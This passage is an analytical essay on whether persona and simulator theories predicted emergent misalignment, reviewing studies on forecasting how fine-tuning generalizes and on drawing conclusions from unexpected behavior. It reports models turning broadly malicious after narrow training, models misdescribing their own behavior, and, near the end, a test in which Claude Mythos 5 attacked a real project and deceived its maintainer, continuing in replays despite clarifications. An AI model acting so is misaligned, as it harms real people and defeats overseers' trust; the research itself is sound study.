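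The same history also counts somewhat against the theory. The essay admits that nobody guided by simulator theory found emergent misalignment first, although its supporters could easily have run the experiment a year or more earlier. The theory may still have implied the result, just as Fresnel's theory implied the bright spot before a critic noticed it. But suppose there was a 60% chance that someone would have published the consequence in those two years if the theory clearly implied it, and a 5% chance if the theory merely allowed it. The probability that nobody published it is then 40% in the first case and 95% in the second, so the lack of a published prediction favors the second by more than 2 to 1. Betley's team had read *Simulators* and were still surprised, which also favors the second case.

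#### The January 2024 post

The essay replies that *Goodbye, Shoggoth* had made the point a year in advance, and quotes a passage from it about reinforcement learning in which human raters score a model's answers. A base model has learned every manipulative trick in its training text, including those of psychopaths and fictional villains. If a simulated assistant happens to try one of these tricks on a rater and gets a high score, training will make the trick more common. The post uses this to explain why such models flatter users, write too much and sound too confident.

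The passage describes the spread of the behavior that raters reward. It does not mention harm beyond that behavior, as in emergent misalignment, but it does include one part of the later explanation, that pre-training supplies the malicious characters. The essay concedes that the passage was mainly about deceit, but says that the extension to malice was obvious.

Another part of the post comes closer, with the example of a base model fine-tuned on all of 4chan, a forum known for trolling, and then given the opening of an academic paper. The model might continue the paper normally, work some trolling into it, or treat it as a text quoted on 4chan. The post predicts some combination of these. This prediction does concern how a fine-tuned model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, but it allows both the narrow and the broad outcome.

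It helps to check such a claim against an old copy of the text. By July 2026 *Goodbye, Shoggoth* carried a note that its author had updated it, and one paragraph mentioned emergent misalignment, which the same paragraph in a November 2025 copy does not mention. The passage that the essay relies on appears in both copies, so there is no sign that the author rewrote it to fit.

### Would the opposite result have fitted too?

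When Marks and colleagues published their theory, a critic on LessWrong objected that they could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are well-meaning and poorly trained. If GPT-4o had remained kind after learning to write such code, supporters could have said the theory correctly predicted a kind but careless persona.

One of the theory's authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, and estimated that about a sixth of them add, for no reason, a command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. The critic answered that real programmers do this all the time to make error messages go away, and that careless programmers vastly outnumber malicious ones. The author responded that only the change matters, because the theory claims that malice becomes more common than it was before fine-tuning.

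An example with invented numbers shows that both have a point. Suppose that 0.1% of the programmers a model can simulate are malicious, 20% are careless and the rest are competent. On a given task, they write insecure code with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.01. Applying the formula to one insecure answer after another gives:

| Insecure answers in training | Malicious | Careless | Competent |
|---|---|---|---|
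| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 79.9% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 45% | 55% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% |

One example makes malice seven times as probable, as the author would expect, but its probability is still below 1%, as the critic would expect. After 20 examples, malice is almost certain. If we swap the first two probabilities, careless programmers write insecure code more often than malicious ones, who may want to avoid suspicion. The probability of malice after 20 examples is then less than one in a million.

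Neither theory specifies these probabilities, so they act as a free parameter. For example, the LessWrong essay lists characters who might keep adding flaws to code, such as a professor's assistant preparing teaching material, a spy and an internet troll. The professor's assistant and the spy would both give ordinary advice about dinner, the spy to avoid discovery, and only the troll would be openly nasty. The writer gives the troll at most about a 20% share, but chose that figure after seeing the results. If GPT-4o had stayed polite, the writer could have explained that too, by pointing to the professor's assistant and the spy.

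The writer also described the coding behavior to a Claude model and asked what might motivate a person to act that way. Claude listed some motives that would affect only the code, such as wanting secret access to a system, and others that would also affect behavior outside coding, such as contempt for the user. Claude did not seem to recognize the experiment at first but recognized it once the writer named it, so its training data probably included discussions of the result. Even so, its list was consistent with the behavior either staying within coding or spreading beyond it.

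Taken literally, the formula also predicts too strong an effect. The real dataset had thousands of examples, enough to make almost any persona that fits slightly better than its rivals nearly certain. Yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only some of the time, and Evans reported that the rate rose gradually during training. A malicious character may behave well on many questions, and the essay also suggests that training stopped before the change was complete. Both explanations are reasonable, but each adds another adjustable quantity. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version, in which fine-tuning is only updating on evidence, is too strong.

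Marks and colleagues have another way to explain results that don't seem to fit their theory of human-like personas. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no, then apologized and said yes. People rarely do this, so it looks like evidence against the theory. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was simulating a consistent character but doing it badly, because it had learned two conflicting things about the Assistant. That may be true, but if every unnatural behavior can be explained as bad simulation, the theory rules out very little. They acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a behavior supports their theory.

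#### A theory can gain without excluding the alternative

The author who answered the critic also said that a lack of emergent misalignment would not have been strong evidence against the theory. This can be consistent with treating its presence as strong evidence for the theory. Suppose broad misalignment has a probability of 0.3 if the persona theory is true and 0.003 if it is false. Broad misalignment then favors the theory by 100 to 1, while narrow behavior would have counted against it by only 0.997/0.7, or about 1.4 to 1.

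So a theory that allowed the narrow outcome can still gain a lot of support from the broad one, as long as 0.3 is an honest estimate of what the theory implied. The critic's objection is that no one wrote down such an estimate before the result. Someone who makes the estimate after seeing the result will tend to remember the malicious programmer and forget the careless one.

After training on old bird names, a model said that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the 19th century. People who use 19th-century bird names are much more likely than others to be from that century, and the critic agreed that the opposite result would be difficult to explain with a persona theory. Although no one forecast the bird-name result, it is better evidence for persona theories than the insecure-code result is, because there is less room to adjust the theories to fit it.

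### "I expected this"

Many people who said they had expected emergent misalignment had no theory to offer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, reports that a number of people on Twitter called the result obvious, and argues that most of them were misdescribing what they had believed. The spread of misalignment from a narrow area to everything else needs explaining, but one person asked what there was to explain, since the researchers had deliberately trained the model to act against people's interests in that narrow area.

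Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how predictable it was. People can show this bias without being dishonest. In a LessWrong discussion about whether recent evidence had counted against older views of AI risk, one participant found it hard not to feel that the evidence merely confirmed what they had always believed.

Mowshowitz thinks Evans can prove his critics wrong because the team surveyed researchers before publishing. The survey is good evidence that the result was not obvious to the respondents. It can't show what a particular person on Twitter would have predicted, so some of the critics' claims may be true. But without a record from before the result, others have little reason to believe any one claim.

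*On Emergent Misalignment* also contains a forecast that is useful because it was dated, gave a probability and could have been wrong. Mowshowitz asked Claude 3.7 about follow-up experiments, and it gave an 85% chance that the effect would appear in base models. One correct forecast is weak evidence of skill, though, since someone guessing by coin toss would have had a 50% chance of being right.

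#### Expecting something strange

A LessWrong commenter made a more careful claim. They had always thought that training would generalize in strange ways nobody could anticipate, and they saw emergent misalignment as an example of the kind of thing they would have predicted five years earlier. Their other examples were a model that cares about manipulating its own reward and a model that cares about some moral principle people can't understand.

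Someone replied that emergent misalignment looks quite different from these. They said the models behave like cartoon villains, which people recognize easily, and that the villains come from the pre-training text. The commenter answered that this was the wrong lesson, that there would be many other strange results, and that the main thing to learn was how poorly people can predict them.

Does one particular strange result support the strangeness view? Imagine there are 100 possible kinds of strange generalization. Under the strangeness view, an experiment has a 90% chance of producing something strange and every kind is equally likely, so each kind has a 0.9% chance. Under the view that training usually generalizes sensibly, the chance of something strange is 10%, or 0.1% for each kind. Under a persona theory, the chance of the kind observed might be 30%.

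| View | Probability of this result | Compared with the strangeness view |
|---|---|---|
| Training generalizes strangely | 0.009 | 1 |
| Training usually generalizes sensibly | 0.001 | 1/9 |
| A persona theory | 0.3 | 33 |

The surprise therefore supports the strangeness view over the sensible view, but it supports the more specific theory even more. The strangeness view can be right in general and still give almost no information about what the model learned.

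Even the support gained over the sensible view depends on how many experiments people tried, because a long enough search will probably produce something strange whichever view is true. The proportion of ordinary fine-tuning runs that generalize strangely would be much more informative.

The surprise does support one claim in the commenter's view, that people are bad at anticipating how models generalize. If that claim is true, researchers should often fail to expect results like this one, and in the survey they did. Their failure doesn't support simulator theory, because that theory is about models and only their behavior can support it.

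### Tests of later consequences

Supporters of a theory proposed after a result can still test it by deriving a new prediction from it. The first such test concerned base models. Some people had suggested that emergent misalignment was a case of the Waluigi effect, in which a model trained to play a good character can easily switch to that character's opposite. The effect is named after the evil counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. If they were right, the safety training that OpenAI gave GPT-4o might have contributed to the misalignment.

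Evans said that his team's results contradict this. When they fine-tuned base models, which had received no such training, on the insecure code, these models also became misaligned, and more so than chat models tested in the same way. Simulator theory implies this result, since the characters come from pre-training.

The fine-tuned base models answered every question with code unless the researchers phrased it like a coding task, so they used only questions phrased that way. This format made every model more misaligned. The comparison between base and chat models is still fair because both answered in the same format, but it doesn't show how base models would answer ordinary questions.

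The result also excludes only one version of the Waluigi thesis. *Goodbye, Shoggoth* explains the effect partly by the evil twins in fiction, and partly by the fact that a liar and an honest person may sound alike until the lie comes out. For example, a used-car salesman who introduces himself as "Honest Joe" could be either. A base model learns about both evil twins and liars, so this version does not depend on safety training. Like simulator theory, the thesis predates the experiment, but its fiction-based version allows almost any result, because the chance of a switch depends on whether it would suit the plot. This gives its supporters another free parameter.

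A second test used the *Terminator* films. The Terminator is a killer in the first film, set in 1984, and protects people in the second. *The persona selection model* describes how Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer like the good Terminator. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it behaved like the evil one. The model should have stayed good if it only copied its training answers, or if it became good or bad according to the quality of those answers. The switch makes sense if the model had learned to enact a character whose story it knew from pre-training.

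Marks and colleagues also cite work by Tice and colleagues (2026) that changed the supposed cause directly. Increasing the share of pre-training text about AI systems that behave badly made the resulting assistants behave worse, and increasing the share about systems that behave well made them behave better. In the insecure-code case, supporters of the theory had to guess the mix of characters from the result. Here the experimenters altered the mix first, and the theory implied which way behavior would change. This supports the general claim that assistants draw on characters from pre-training, but the experiment did not test whether the effects of narrow training spread.

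*Goodbye, Shoggoth* says that assistant training leaves a consistent bias in the characters a model produces, as if one author were writing them all. If so, the bias should also appear when the model writes the user's words. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss decides between an easy probability question and a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads", which led to the harmless task, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

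*Goodbye, Shoggoth* described an author-like bias in assistants, and its writer has called this result proof of that bias. That is too strong, since the model here was writing the user's part. But the post predated the experiment, and the result fits it more closely than emergent misalignment fits the passage about raters.

#### Training on ethical theories

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct later test. It examines whether narrow training on good answers makes a model better in general, and whether the model then takes on a specific character or just becomes a generic good assistant.

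The researchers started with a small model, Mistral 7B, that they had trained to be helpful but not safe. It gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They then wrote four sets of principles. Three came from ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges actions by their results; deontology, which puts moral rules first; and virtue ethics, which focuses on good character. The fourth, called Subordinate, required the model to defer to human authority. Another model used each set to criticize and rewrite unsafe answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the small model on the rewritten answers.

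Each narrow model was trained on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safety examples about only one subject, either harassment or illegal acts. All became much safer on other subjects. Even the least safe narrow model gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model.

A generic good assistant could explain that improvement. To test for specific characters, Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements, for example that one should follow moral rules whatever the consequences. They ranked each model's agreement with its own theory twice, first against its agreement with the other theories and then against the other models' agreement with that theory. Each ranking gave four points for first place and one for last, so a model could score at most eight.

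| Training principles | Broad safety training | Narrow safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 8 | 8 |
| Consequentialism | 8 | 7 |
| Deontology | 6 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

Random rankings would earn 5 points on average, so the Subordinate models did no better than chance. The virtue scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics. The results for the other two theories give the clearest support. Consequentialist training made models more utilitarian and less deontological, and deontological training did the opposite. The persona selection model implied the direction of both changes, and nobody could have used these results to build it.

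Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that training on a narrow subject can produce a distinctive ethical persona. Their results count against the idea that every set of principles leads to the same good assistant. But the rewritten answers may have included reasons typical of each theory. A model that learned to refuse requests by mentioning bad consequences might then agree with statements about consequences without having acquired a whole character. Testing what the models choose in moral dilemmas, rather than which statements they agree with, would help separate these explanations. Li, Dai and colleagues also report evidence against persona accounts of emergent misalignment.

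The researchers say that the Subordinate models trained on broad data often hedged instead of agreeing. These models openly disagreed with statements about deference only 5% of the time, but they rarely disagreed with the other statements either, so the low rate does little to support the prediction. Another possible explanation is that pre-training text contains too few coherent characters of this type. That would fit the persona selection model, but obedient servants are not rare in books, and inferring their rarity from the poor scores would again be fitting a free parameter. Researchers could avoid this by measuring how well a base model simulates each type of character before they fine-tune it, and then checking whether the characters it simulates best spread furthest.

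## Can unexpected generalization be forecast?

The survey by Betley's team showed that some researchers did not expect emergent misalignment, but it did not show whether a better method would have predicted it. Suppose an easy check before fine-tuning would have shown that a model was likely to give malicious advice. The advice would still be evidence about the model, but evaluators who skipped the check would have been surprised because they used poor methods. If the best available methods had all given the advice a low probability, it would count against the hypotheses behind those methods.

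In 2026 several teams tested methods that might serve as such a check. Their results show how predictable effects similar to emergent misalignment are now, but they can't show that anyone could have foreseen emergent misalignment itself, because all the teams did their work after its discovery.

### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization and that a model's internal activity before the harmful training shows where it will misbehave afterwards. They took 2,000 prompts that people had written to chatbots, told a small model to act evil, and kept the 822 that it answered in a clearly harmful way, so that every prompt left room for harm. They then studied 12 model-dataset pairs, drawn from six models and four harmful datasets (insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports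 advice).

Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity at one layer as it read the end of each prompt. Write a(x) for the resulting list of numbers for prompt x, and μ for the average list over all the training prompts. The distance of x from the training data is

d(x) = 1 − cos(a(x), μ),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. The distance is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

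Another language model scored the harmfulness of each fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and averaged the scores in each group. Across the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. The same models showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning (−0.07).

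Averaging makes the correlation between distance and score look stronger than it is for single prompts. If distance explained only about 5% of the variation between individual scores (a correlation of about −0.23), averaging the scores in groups of 20 would cancel enough of the remaining variation to strengthen the correlation to about −0.73. The reported correlation is therefore good evidence about which groups of prompts are risky, but it doesn't show how well an evaluator could forecast the answer to one prompt.

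If distance matters, the format of the training data should matter too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as requests to complete a piece of code, and did the same with a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also turned the insecure code into bad advice about programming. The content stayed the same, but the code format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5% compared with the advice format. This supports the earlier suggestion that bad advice causes more misalignment than bad code partly because it is more like the test questions.

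### How far this is prediction

The distances come from the model before fine-tuning, so its later behavior can't have affected them. But the researchers already knew that these datasets cause misalignment, and the main distance depends only on the training questions, so good and bad medical advice given in reply to the same questions would be equally far from any prompt. An evaluator who had used this method in 2024 could have forecast which prompts the training would affect most, but not that it would make the model malicious.

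The researchers also reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest, so the choice of layer was fitted to the result. This probably exaggerated the correlation but can't have created it. With about 42 groups of prompts, the best of 60 layers with no real relation to harmfulness would typically give a correlation of only about −0.36. Li and colleagues also found the same pattern at many of the other layers they tested.

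The choice of distance measure mattered more in one case. When the researchers used straight-line distance instead of the angle, the correlation became positive for the Gemma model trained on insecure code. They attribute this to the overall size of the model's internal activity, which varies a lot between prompts and dominates the straight-line distance. That is plausible, but they worked it out after seeing the result. An evaluator with a new model would need to know in advance which measure to trust.

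Altered prompts were a harder test. The researchers took the eight questions from the original study and paraphrased them or added random tokens at the end. Adding tokens could change the average harmfulness of the answers to a question by 50 points or more. Distance barely predicted these changes, with correlations between −0.23 and +0.07.

Li and colleagues then used the fine-tuned models' scores on the 822 prompts to find the direction in the original model's activity that best matched harmfulness. This direction did much better on the altered questions, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. Since they had not used those questions to fit it, these results are predictions in the philosophers' sense. But an evaluator would have to fine-tune the model and grade hundreds of answers to find the direction, so they couldn't use it as a warning before training.

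Zhang and colleagues had found something similar a few months earlier. On questions left out of the fit, a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. They point out that the original model can't be the whole explanation, because different datasets would then cause the same misalignment on any given question.

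Taken together, these results make the location of misalignment partly predictable. They give much less help with whether a new dataset will cause it.

### Distance and personas

Li and colleagues also use distance to argue against persona explanations. If fine-tuning simply gave a model an evil character, they reason, the model should behave like one that has been told to be evil. They compared three ways of making the same four models harmful, this time on all 2,000 prompts:

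| Method | Average correlation with distance | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.66 to +0.69 |
| Eight examples of evil answers | +0.43 | −0.01 to +0.77 |

Only fine-tuning made all four models more harmful near the training data. This is evidence against a complete switch to a character that is equally evil everywhere, but weaker evidence against the persona selection model, which allows the Assistant to differ between contexts. Averaging the results for evil instructions conceals a large difference between models. In the Olmo model, the instruction gave a correlation of −0.66, almost the same as fine-tuning.

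A second experiment tested whether misalignment has the same internal cause in different models. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the internal direction linked to its own misalignment reduced this rate to 1.3%. Removing the corresponding direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3%. If one evil persona, stored in the same direction, caused the misalignment in both models, removing either direction should have reduced it. The test covered only one pair of models, but its result is hard to reconcile with that version of the theory.

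### How training on one value affects others

Training on good behavior can have unexpected effects too. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. One is giving honest feedback on creative work even when the user wants praise. They trained four base models on one value at a time and measured how this changed the models' adherence to the others.

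They used two training methods, supervised fine-tuning and a method that teaches a model to prefer one of two answers. The tests were scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Let a be the original model's adherence to a value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a′ its adherence after training on another value. The effect of the training is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and G = (a′ − a) / a otherwise.

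If adherence rises from 0.6 to 0.8, training has closed half of the remaining gap, so G is 0.5. If adherence instead falls from 0.6 to 0.3, G is −0.5. The comparison of forecasts used 49 training values and all 66 test values.

To forecast these effects, the researchers had each model write answers that supported a value and answers that opposed it. The difference in the model's average internal activity between the two sets represents the value. If two values have similar representations, training on one should also increase adherence to the other. The researchers also tried estimating the direction in which training would push the model's activity.

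Predictions from the best methods based on internal activity had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, while comparing written descriptions of the values gave only 0.05. Evaluators who predict generalization from how similar two values sound may therefore do little better than chance.

This test was closer to a real forecast than the one by Li and colleagues. The researchers chose the layer by checking where the representation steered the model's behavior most strongly on separate questions, without looking at the effects they wanted to predict. They also built the representations without using the training data or the test scenarios.

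A correlation of 0.45 still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Part of the reason is that similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. But this limitation alone would still allow a correlation of up to about 0.89. Building the representations from real training examples did not help either, which is puzzling. One of the two best methods improved only slightly, within the range of chance, and the other became much worse. The researchers suggest that this is because their artificial examples contrasted the values more sharply.

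The researchers also used this idea to predict that a model trained on six similar values would keep to them better under pressure than one trained on six dissimilar values. They trained 64 models, each on a different set of six values, then inserted an answer that violated those values into each conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Robustness correlated at 0.43 with the similarity of the values' internal representations and at 0.12 with the similarity of their descriptions. The researchers deliberately included unusually similar and unusually dissimilar sets, so the correlation would probably be weaker for sets chosen at random.

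### Trying it on another model

The most accurate and most direct method was to predict the effects of training on one model from the effects of the same kind of training on another. In the data from Liu and colleagues, these effects had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.94. The correlation between the effects of the two kinds of training was lower, at 0.58 to 0.69.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, found the same ordering in a study of 24 traits, including power-seeking, cooperation and spitefulness. They tried to forecast how fine-tuning a model to show one trait would change the others:

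| Basis for the forecast | Rank correlation with the result |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, without access to the results | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |

One set of Claude's forecasts was based on the assumption that traits go together in models as they do in people. These forecasts did about as well as the others (0.32), but some were strikingly wrong. For example, cooperative people tend to be agreeable and care about others, but training models to cooperate made them less agreeable, less caring, and more willing to help with harmful requests.

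Testing an instruction takes very little compute compared with fine-tuning, so a correlation of 0.58 makes it a useful first check. If an instruction to cooperate already makes a model help with harmful requests, developers' surprise at the same effect after training mainly shows that they didn't try the instruction first. But Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of model, trait and method only once, so some of the differences they measured may come from the random seed.

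### Inferred beliefs and self-descriptions

Evaluators can also predict a model's choices by working out what it believes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and guessing the results of social science experiments. The models had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision for others, such as whether to accept a bet.

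They assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, represents how strongly the model believes that, say, a certain player is the werewolf. For a yes-or-no decision,

log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of z,

where the log-odds of p is log(p / (1 − p)), and α and β are fitted separately for each kind of question. Suppose a bet gains two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one otherwise. It is worth taking if the probability is above one third, so a model with z = 0.4 should usually accept and one with z = 0.2 should usually refuse.

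Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. They remained accurate for question types and subject areas not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Researchers can therefore use a hypothesis about what a model believes to predict choices they didn't use to form the hypothesis. But the method needs the model's answers to other questions about the same case, and the study covered only single yes-or-no decisions. The method can't forecast what a model will believe after further training or how it will act over a long task.

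A simpler way to forecast a model's behavior is to ask the model what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with 12 models and nine evaluations of behaviors such as lying under pressure and breaking rules. One evaluation measured, for each of many school subjects, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Llama 3.3 wrongly predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

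Across all the evaluations, models' predictions of their own behavior had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behavior. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models were given the exact test questions. Their predictions of how AI agents that are capable would generally answer those questions worked just as well (0.28), and the average measured behavior of other models was a much better predictor (0.53). The models' predictions seem to contain some information about AI assistants in general but very little that is specific to the model making them.

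Self-descriptions were also biased. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than those of AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar fixed their main claims before scoring the final test data but added this comparison afterwards. In the study by Hunter and colleagues, models forecasting how training would change them got the direction of change right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 5.5. If a model says it would never deceive a user and then does, the surprise is mostly evidence that such statements are unreliable.

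### What a forecast must specify

Correlations show whether a method ranks outcomes roughly correctly, but to learn from a particular surprise, evaluators need a forecast of what should happen and how likely it is.

#### The behavior and its rate

A useful forecast specifies the behavior, how it will be measured, and how often it must occur for the forecast to be correct, because a vague forecast such as "the model may become misaligned" is compatible with almost any result. For example, a forecast could say that more than 5% of answers will score below 30 for alignment. The rate matters because a model that threatens users in one in a million conversations may have learned very different rules from a model that does so in one in five.

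Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, show that forecasts of rates can be quite accurate. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers about one subject and compared the rate of that behavior there with the rate on other subjects. The two rates followed the formula

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject),

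where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. If half of a model's medical answers are unsafe, the formula implies that about 31% of its answers on the new subject will be. If 84% of its medical answers are unsafe, it implies about 54%.

When the researchers fitted the formula to all but one of the models and applied it to the one left out, it typically explained 94% of the variation in flattery and 67% of the variation in unsafe answers. Olmo was an exception for one pair of subjects, where its unsafe behavior spread much less than the other models' did. The method forecasts how far a problem will spread once it exists, because an evaluator first has to fine-tune the new model and measure its behavior on the training subject.

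#### The conditions

A forecast also has to name the model, the training data, the training method and the prompts. For the GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues trained partly on insecure code, a forecast of "under 1% misaligned answers" would be right for the standard questions and badly wrong for the code template. A forecaster who didn't specify the format could claim success either way.

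#### The probability

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, come closest to meeting all of these requirements. They wrote more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a certain model on a certain dataset would increase one of 16 kinds of bad behavior. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the changes harmless training causes in the same model. The forecaster had to give a probability, and the final test used stronger models and datasets the researchers had set aside.

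Leading language models did poorly when asked directly whether a behavior would increase. Given one randomly chosen case where the behavior increased and one where it did not, they assigned a higher probability to the case with the increase between 48% and 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. When models forecast their own behavior, the figure was 45%.

Dividing the problem into parts raised the figure to 80%. A language model read the dataset and scored how consistently and broadly it encouraged bad behavior. A simple formula then combined these scores with how often that behavior had appeared in earlier experiments and how often the model being trained had shown it beforehand.

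The probabilities were also fairly good. Chen and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the behavior increased, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and their method scored 0.134. Since the behavior increased in about 22% of cases, a forecaster who always said 22% would have scored about 0.17.

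The method has important limits. It covers only kinds of misbehavior that someone has already named, and the researchers based the score for breadth on what they knew about emergent misalignment. They measured behavior with multiple-choice questions after training on only 1,000 examples. Using the forecasts to remove suspicious training examples usually improved the models' results on those questions but had no clear benefit in longer conversations.

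Evaluators who state probabilities can later check how accurate they were. If they give a 2% probability to each of 50 behaviors, about one should occur even if their judgment is perfect. If ten occur, their forecasts were too low, and the next such surprise will be weak evidence that a particular model is unusual.

#### Probabilities under each hypothesis

An overall probability is still not enough to interpret a surprise, because it mixes an evaluator's hypotheses together. Suppose two evaluators both give a 7% chance that more than 5% of a model's answers will be malicious, but for different reasons:

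| | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a broad change | 10% | 2% |
| Probability of the result under a narrow habit | 1% | 6% |
| Probability of the result under a broad change | 60% | 50% |
| Overall forecast | 7% | 7% |
| Probability of a broad change after the result | 87% | 15% |

The result surprises both evaluators equally, but the first should now believe in a broad change and the second should still doubt it. They disagree mainly about how often a narrow habit would produce malicious answers, which they can investigate by reading the training data or running controls. If they write down these probabilities before the test, neither can adjust them afterwards to fit the result.

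## What should a safety assessment conclude from a behavior nobody anticipated?

Evaluators writing a safety assessment have to state what a surprising result shows about the model, and sometimes recommend what to do. An unexpected behavior can suggest four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

### Four claims about a model

Suppose a user asks a model to fix a program, and the model deletes the user's backups without permission.

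| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Occurrence: the model did this once | A complete record of the run, and a check that no software fault or person was responsible |
| Rate: it does this in a certain share of runs under stated conditions | Many runs under those conditions, including the uneventful ones |
| Disposition: it tends to do similar things in other situations | New situations that differ from the original, with controls |
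| Training cause: a certain part of its training produced the disposition | Models trained with and without that part, preferably several of each |

A single well-documented surprise can prove that the behavior occurred, but it leaves the other three claims open. The deletion may have depended on an odd phrase in the request, or it may have followed from a rule such as "remove whatever slows down the task", which would affect much more than backups. Even if tests confirmed that rule, the model could have learned it from pre-training text, from rewards for finishing quickly or from a few bad examples in a fine-tuning dataset.

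### An attack on a real project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

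In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the simulated network. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

The model was expected to hack something because that was its task, but not to choose a real target and deceive a real person. Out-Law quotes UK AISI as saying that it had never before seen unprompted deception of this severity against a real person. AISI had not been testing for such behavior. Its *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems.

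The records prove that Mythos 5 did this. They also give a rough rate for a broader kind of behavior, since the model acted against real people or organizations in nine of its 43 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 10% to 36%. For an event seen in only one run, such as the most serious attack, the interval is from under 0.1% to about 12%.

Both estimates apply only to this test. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI acknowledging that its design choices partly enabled the behavior. Ordinary users would not have the same settings, and few ask a model to break into a network.

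Choosing the right denominator for an incident rate can be harder than counting the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Four in 481 million is not the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it can, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to attack anything real. The first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access and passed on only 9.2 million transcripts.

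### Replaying the attack

When AISI first announced the incident, it did not know at what point Mythos 5 had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The model had called the people it targeted "personas", so one explanation was that it had honestly mistaken them for simulated characters it was allowed to attack.

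*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, tested this explanation. During a long task, software periodically condenses the record of the model's work into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers started from the point in the original run where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, edited the summary, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

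The researchers varied the number of clarifications in the summary from 0 to 16. These indicated, for example, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was using the real internet. The researchers ran 25 replays at each of nine levels. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the clarifications did not make it attack less, and even with all 16 it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

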